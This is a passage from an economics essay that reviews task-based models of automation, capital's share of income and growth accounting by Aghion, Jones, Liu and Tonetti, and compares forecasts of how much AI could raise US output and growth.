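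Under these assumptions, the capital share tends to return to its steady level if something moves it away. Suppose θ is 1%, the first machines in a new task have a quality of 2(1−β), and improvements reduce spending on existing automated tasks by 1.5% a year. New automation then adds half a percentage point of national income to the capital share each year. At a share of one third, improvements subtract the same amount, so the share stays constant. If the share were 40%, improvements would subtract 0.6 points, and the share would gradually fall back toward one third.

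A stable capital share depends heavily on the quality of the first machines used in each newly automated task. If these machines were always equally good, automation would add less and less to the capital share as fewer tasks remained, and the share would tend to zero. Jones and Liu also build a version in which firms choose how much research to devote to automation and how much to improving machines, and this version can also produce balanced growth.

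When automation and machine improvement proceed at different rates, their model gives another explanation for the recent US pattern. A slowdown in machine improvement lowers both growth and the labour share, so automation does not have to start and stop. In the worst case for workers, each new machine is only slightly cheaper than the labour it replaces, and old machines stop improving. Output per person then grows while wages do not.

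Jones and Liu use US output per hour and the labour share from 1947 to 2019 to infer the paths of β and Z that would produce them. β and Z rise at broadly similar rates until the early 1990s. Between 2000 and 2010, automation speeds up sharply while Z falls, as if many of the new machines were barely better than workers. After 2010, both rise slowly. Because Jones and Liu choose two unknown series to match two observed ones, the close fit does not test the model.

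## How well does the evidence support the model?

The model's main results require σ to be below 1. Most of the evidence comes from estimates of a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of about 0.3 from a 2022 meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval.

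These numbers are an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, which is substitution between tasks, but they can also automate further tasks. Estimates for capital and labour may pick up both responses, while σ covers only substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore use a value of 0.3. (In the 2017 model the two elasticities are equal, because automation there does not respond to wages.)

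All the estimates imply that tasks are complements, but the long-run capital share in the model is sensitive to the exact value of σ. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.5, growth at 2% and capital worth three years of output, the share was one third. With the same growth and capital, it would be 8% if σ were 0.3 and 62% if σ were 0.7. A different constant value of A would bring either figure back to one third, so the observed capital share is not enough to determine σ.

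Jones and Tonetti provide separate evidence from computers. They find that the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When σ is below 1, a fall in an input's price reduces its share of income. Computers also took over more tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the effect of falling prices must have been strong. The data were released in December 2024, so they don't include later spending on AI chips.

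### Capital shares and robots

Aghion and colleagues present US data in which capital's share of income has risen since about 2000 in many industries, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail trade. The exceptions are education, health and government, where capital's share has been flat or has risen slightly since 1990. Aghion and colleagues do not explain the large fall in these three sectors between 1950 and 1980, but the model would produce such a fall if capital became more plentiful while there was little new automation.

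Automation is clearly not the only influence on the capital share. In transport equipment manufacturing, the share has risen in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen in Italy and Britain since 1995. By 2014 it was above 50% in the United States and around 20% in Britain.

Aghion and colleagues found little correlation between robot adoption and changes in capital shares across US industries from 2004 to 2014. They cite a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007, that also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, although labour productivity rose more where firms adopted robots. In his review of Aghion and colleagues, Trammell counts this as support for the model, in which capital accumulation can cancel automation's effect on income shares.

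The evidence supports the model only weakly. Carmakers installed more than 56% of the new US industrial robots in 2014, so comparing robot use with capital shares across industries depends heavily on one industry, and robots are only a small part of automation. The model also allows the capital share to rise, fall or stay the same as automation proceeds, so almost any result would have been compatible with it.

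### Profits in the capital share

If the capital share is measured as all the income that workers do not receive, it includes firms' profits from market power as well as the return on capital. Aghion and colleagues mention market power as another possible reason for the rising capital share. Benzell replies that researchers who study market power dispute what the statistics measure. In their view, profits have risen and the share going to physical capital has probably fallen.

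Benzell reaches this view by elimination. If tasks are complements, he argues, the capital share should not be rising, especially when growth and interest rates are low. If they are substitutes, the economy should be moving towards an AK model, which he also considers unlikely. This argument has less force in the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, because automation can raise the capital share there even when tasks are complements. But his explanation of the profits challenges the model. In a 2022 paper, Benzell and two co-authors suggest that some recorded profits are earnings of scarce inputs that complement automation. If so, labour is not the only bottleneck, and part of the income that the model assigns to workers would go to the owners of those inputs.

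The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the latest labour share at 53.0%, which leaves 47% for everything else, including profits. The labour share has fallen over 25 years to seven percentage points below the bottom of its post-war range. In the model's main case with θ at 1%, a change that large takes 50 years, even when machines start with only 60% of tasks. Either automation has been faster than in that example, or something else, such as growing profits, explains part of the fall.

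### Accounting for past growth

Jones and Tonetti test the theory more directly by working out where US productivity growth came from. Productivity in private business, measured by the Solow residual, grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

Jones and Tonetti first calculate C, the labour-augmenting term, from output per unit of labour and the labour share. They then choose B, the capital-augmenting term, so that B and C together account for all productivity growth. This gives growth rates of 2.3% a year for C and −1.0% for B. Weighting these by the labour share of 0.65 and the capital share of 0.35 gives productivity growth of roughly 1.2% a year.

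C can grow because general productivity rises, because people get better at their tasks, or because automation concentrates them on fewer tasks. Automation contributes θ/(1−σ), as in the 2017 model, if newly automated tasks use as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least that much, since machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as complex mathematics. Their results are therefore upper or lower bounds.

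No statistical agency publishes θ, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do in a sector, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. The averages for private business are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

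With σ at 0.3, automation at that rate adds 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of C, slightly more than C's entire growth. General productivity and people's own improvement together therefore contributed at most −0.1%. So nearly all productivity growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their own tasks. With a capital share of 0.35, that difference adds about 1.3 points to productivity growth.

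In this framework, switching a task from people to machines does not itself raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate. Tasks already automated would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero. Further improvements would then have applied to almost none of the economy's spending, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared.

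The table shows how these results for private business change with σ and with the automation rate.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, θ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from general productivity and people's improvement (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, in points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost without automation after 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | none given |

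A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The last column matters most because machines may have had almost no lead over people if ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and they have not yet calculated margins of error. They also acknowledge that one assumption behind the counterfactual need not be true, namely that research on machines would have continued as before even though firms could not use them for new tasks.

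If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, individual industries would have lost less, from at least 20% of productivity growth in computer manufacturing to 57% in motor vehicles, mainly because the losses would have had less time to build up.

The estimates are also still changing. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at five percentage points or more, but their March version lowers this to three or more across the sectors they study. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

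### Comparing the 2017 model with these estimates

The estimated automation rate has been fairly steady since 1950, with a slight slowdown after 2000, which is close to the constant θ that Aghion and colleagues assumed. Their formula for long-run growth, θ/(1−σ), gives 2.4% a year when θ is 1.7% and σ is 0.3. Output per hour in US nonfarm business has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is a good match for such a simple formula, but a σ of 0.5 would have given 3.4%.

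The 2017 model's assumption that machines get no better relative to workers does not fit the data. If β rose from 33% to 81% and σ is 0.3, the model's formulas make C grow 4.2 percentage points a year faster than B, but the measured gap is 3.3 points. Given actual capital growth, 73 years of the larger gap would have brought the capital share to almost 80%, but it reached 42%. General productivity growth raises B and C equally, so it cannot explain the difference, and machines must have improved relative to workers.

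The size of this lead is less certain. If every automated task uses the same amount of capital, as Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed in 2017, a lead of about 0.9 percentage points a year would close the gap. Jones and Tonetti get a much larger lead because, in their estimates, newly automated tasks use more capital than older ones. They also note that Jones and Liu, under different assumptions, found little growth in the average productivity of machines in manufacturing since 1960.

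### How much could AI add?

With unlimited capital, output would be L/(1−β)² when A is 1 and ρ is −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Automating 90% of tasks, starting from none, could therefore raise output 100-fold. But with the same elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software would add only about 2% to GDP.

The two figures are consistent. Suppose that tasks receiving a fraction s of all spending become unlimited while the inputs to every other task stay the same. Output then rises by a factor of

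(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software receives about 2% of spending, so with σ at 0.5 the formula gives a factor of 1/0.98, a gain of 2%. In the 100-fold example, every task receives the same spending at the start, so s is 0.9 and the formula gives a factor of 10. The other factor of 10 comes from workers moving into the remaining tenth of the tasks, each of which then gets ten times as much labour. If the people and equipment that now produce software also moved to other work, the gain from software would double, but only to about 4%. The results differ mainly because software's share of spending is so much smaller than the 90% share in the example.

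An intermediate case is more relevant to AI. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and that this work currently earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3 and nothing else changing, output rises by a little under a fifth. The table shows output under the same production function if displaced workers move into the remaining jobs, and if capital then grows until its ratio to output returns to its earlier level.

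| Output relative to today | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs stay where they are | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining jobs | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital also grows in proportion to output | 2.7 | 4.0 |

With σ at 0.3, moving the workers would at first cut wages by more than 60%, because twice as many people would be competing for the remaining jobs while capital stayed the same. As capital caught up, wages would rise to 2.7 times today's level. The calculation optimistically assumes that a former accountant can do a nurse's or an electrician's job as well as the people who do it now, and moving the workers and building up the capital could both take many years. Even so, a low σ alone does not make the long-run gain from AI small.

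### Slow gains or explosive growth?

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks will delay the large gains from AI, because growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. His favourite precedent is computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

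The precedent shows that enormous progress in some tasks can leave overall growth unchanged, but it is less informative about a technology that spreads quickly to many new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, most past growth depended on automating new tasks, so an AI that did this much faster should raise growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones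 and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by "introspection". In the slower scenario, whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for 75 years.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) give more weight to the size of the possible gain in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They consider it plausible, though far from certain, that AI that can broadly replace workers would speed up growth about tenfold. One reason they give is that automating many tasks quickly would raise output by a very large amount within a few years.

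The growth rate in the 100-fold example depends on how long automation takes. With θ at 1%, machines take 230 years to reach 90% of tasks, and a 100-fold rise over that period is growth of 2% a year. The same rise over 20 years would be growth of 26% a year. Capital would then limit growth, because the example economy, which invests 21% of its output, cannot sustain growth above 16% a year.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti disagree with them about both the bottlenecks and the timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how much each side thinks weak links constrain growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. The post puts 2040 growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario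 at 13%, compared with just under 10% in the March version, so this forecast also seems to vary between versions.

US productivity figures show no acceleration so far. Output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, while Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with income per person growing at 4.2%. This is evidence against the fast scenario as a description of the economy up to now, but it is little evidence about whether growth would accelerate after AI takes over more tasks.
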